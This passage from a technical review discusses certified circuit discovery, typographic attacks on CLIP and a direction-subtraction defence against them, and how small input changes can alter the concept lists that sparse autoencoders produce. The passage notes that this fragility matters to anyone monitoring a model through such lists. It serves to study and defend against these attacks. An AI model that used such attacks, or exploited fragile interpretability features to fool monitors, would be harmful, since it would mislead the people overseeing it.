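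This argument does not fully support the theorem. Under the theorem, a certified decision stays the same after r edits, but a share above one half can still be below τ. Suppose the search includes a particular neuron unless the examples contain one unusual image. On a set without it, the neuron appears in every run and is certified. If someone adds four copies of the image, the sampling deletes all four with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.66. The neuron's share falls to 66%, and the method abstains. Up to r edits can therefore remove the certificate, but they cannot turn a certified inclusion into a certified exclusion.

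In practice, dropping unstable components seems to improve the circuits, though the certificate does not cover accuracy. Anani and colleagues measured the network's accuracy with only the circuit active. It was 94% for the certified crocodile circuit, which left out neurons that responded to irrelevant features such as birds. They tested two ResNets and a vision transformer on ImageNet and on four collections of unusual or altered images. On those four collections, certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than uncertified ones and used up to 41% fewer neurons. In GPT-2 Small, a language model, certified circuits used up to 80% fewer connections with equal or better accuracy.

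The guarantee relates only indirectly to adversarial examples. An attacked image can count as one of the permitted edits, so a few attacked images in the example set cannot reverse a certified decision about the circuit, although the network may still misclassify all of them.

### Text written on objects

Researchers can sometimes find the circuit behind an attack against which no norm-based certificate would be useful. In a typographic attack, someone adds plainly visible text to an image, and a model such as CLIP classifies the image by the text instead of the object. A white label of 100 × 40 pixels over a mid-grey area changes 12,000 colour values by half their range, an l2 distance of about 55. The largest certified l2 radius that Cohen and colleagues reported for ImageNet was 3.

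In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits in vision transformers, including a version of CLIP. They treated attention heads and the blocks between them as nodes, and the information each passes to later ones as connections. To find the circuit for a class, they compared each image with a version in which another model had painted over the object. They replaced the information on one connection at a time with its value from the painted-over image, and left the connection out of the circuit if this hardly affected the class's score. For typographic attacks, they compared images with and without the added text.

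They then weaken the attack circuit. For each component in it, they average the difference between its activations on attacked and clean images to get a direction v. When the model processes a new image, they measure how far the component's activations h extend along v and subtract that part:

new h = h − α × max(0, c) × v, where c = (h·v) / (v·v)

The strength α is adjustable, and setting α = 1 removes the activations' component along v. If c is negative, the activations already point away from the attack and stay as they are. Żukowska and colleagues report that this intervention defends CLIP against typographic attacks, and that a similar one corrects confusions between similar classes.

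This meets an important requirement for a mechanistic explanation, because changing the named components makes the attack fail. The evidence for the circuit would be stronger if the same subtraction along other connections had less effect, since removing an attack direction almost anywhere might help. The defence also has no guarantee, because the directions are averages over known attacks, and a label with different words or lettering might act through other directions.

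Proving that no label works would require precisely defining which labels are permitted. Mangal and colleagues suggested certifying rotations by bounding the angle, and one could bound a label's position and size in the same way. The wording is harder to bound because there are so many possible texts and no obvious measure of distance between them.

### Explanations that small changes can alter

An explanation computed from an input can be as fragile as a classification. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* studies this in language models. Researchers usually judge sparse autoencoders by how well they reconstruct a model's activations and how easily people can interpret the features, or concepts, they find. Li, Srinivas and colleagues instead searched for small input changes that would alter the concepts, and found that such changes can manipulate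 the explanation.

The list of concepts an autoencoder finds in a model's activations can be fragile even if the model itself is robust. Suppose the autoencoder keeps only the 32 largest numbers it computes, and the 32nd and 33rd are 0.501 and 0.500. A tiny change in the activations can reverse their order, which replaces one concept in the list with another. A certificate for the model's answer does not rule this out, because the answer and the list are different functions of the input.

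For image models, the formula that certifies a classifier could also certify the list. If the autoencoder's numbers are jointly L-Lipschitz in the l2 norm, the list stays the same within a radius of (gap between the 32nd and 33rd numbers) / (√2 × L). With a gap of 0.001 and L = 1, that radius is 0.0007. Anyone monitoring a model through such a list would therefore need to know the gap as well as the names of the concepts.
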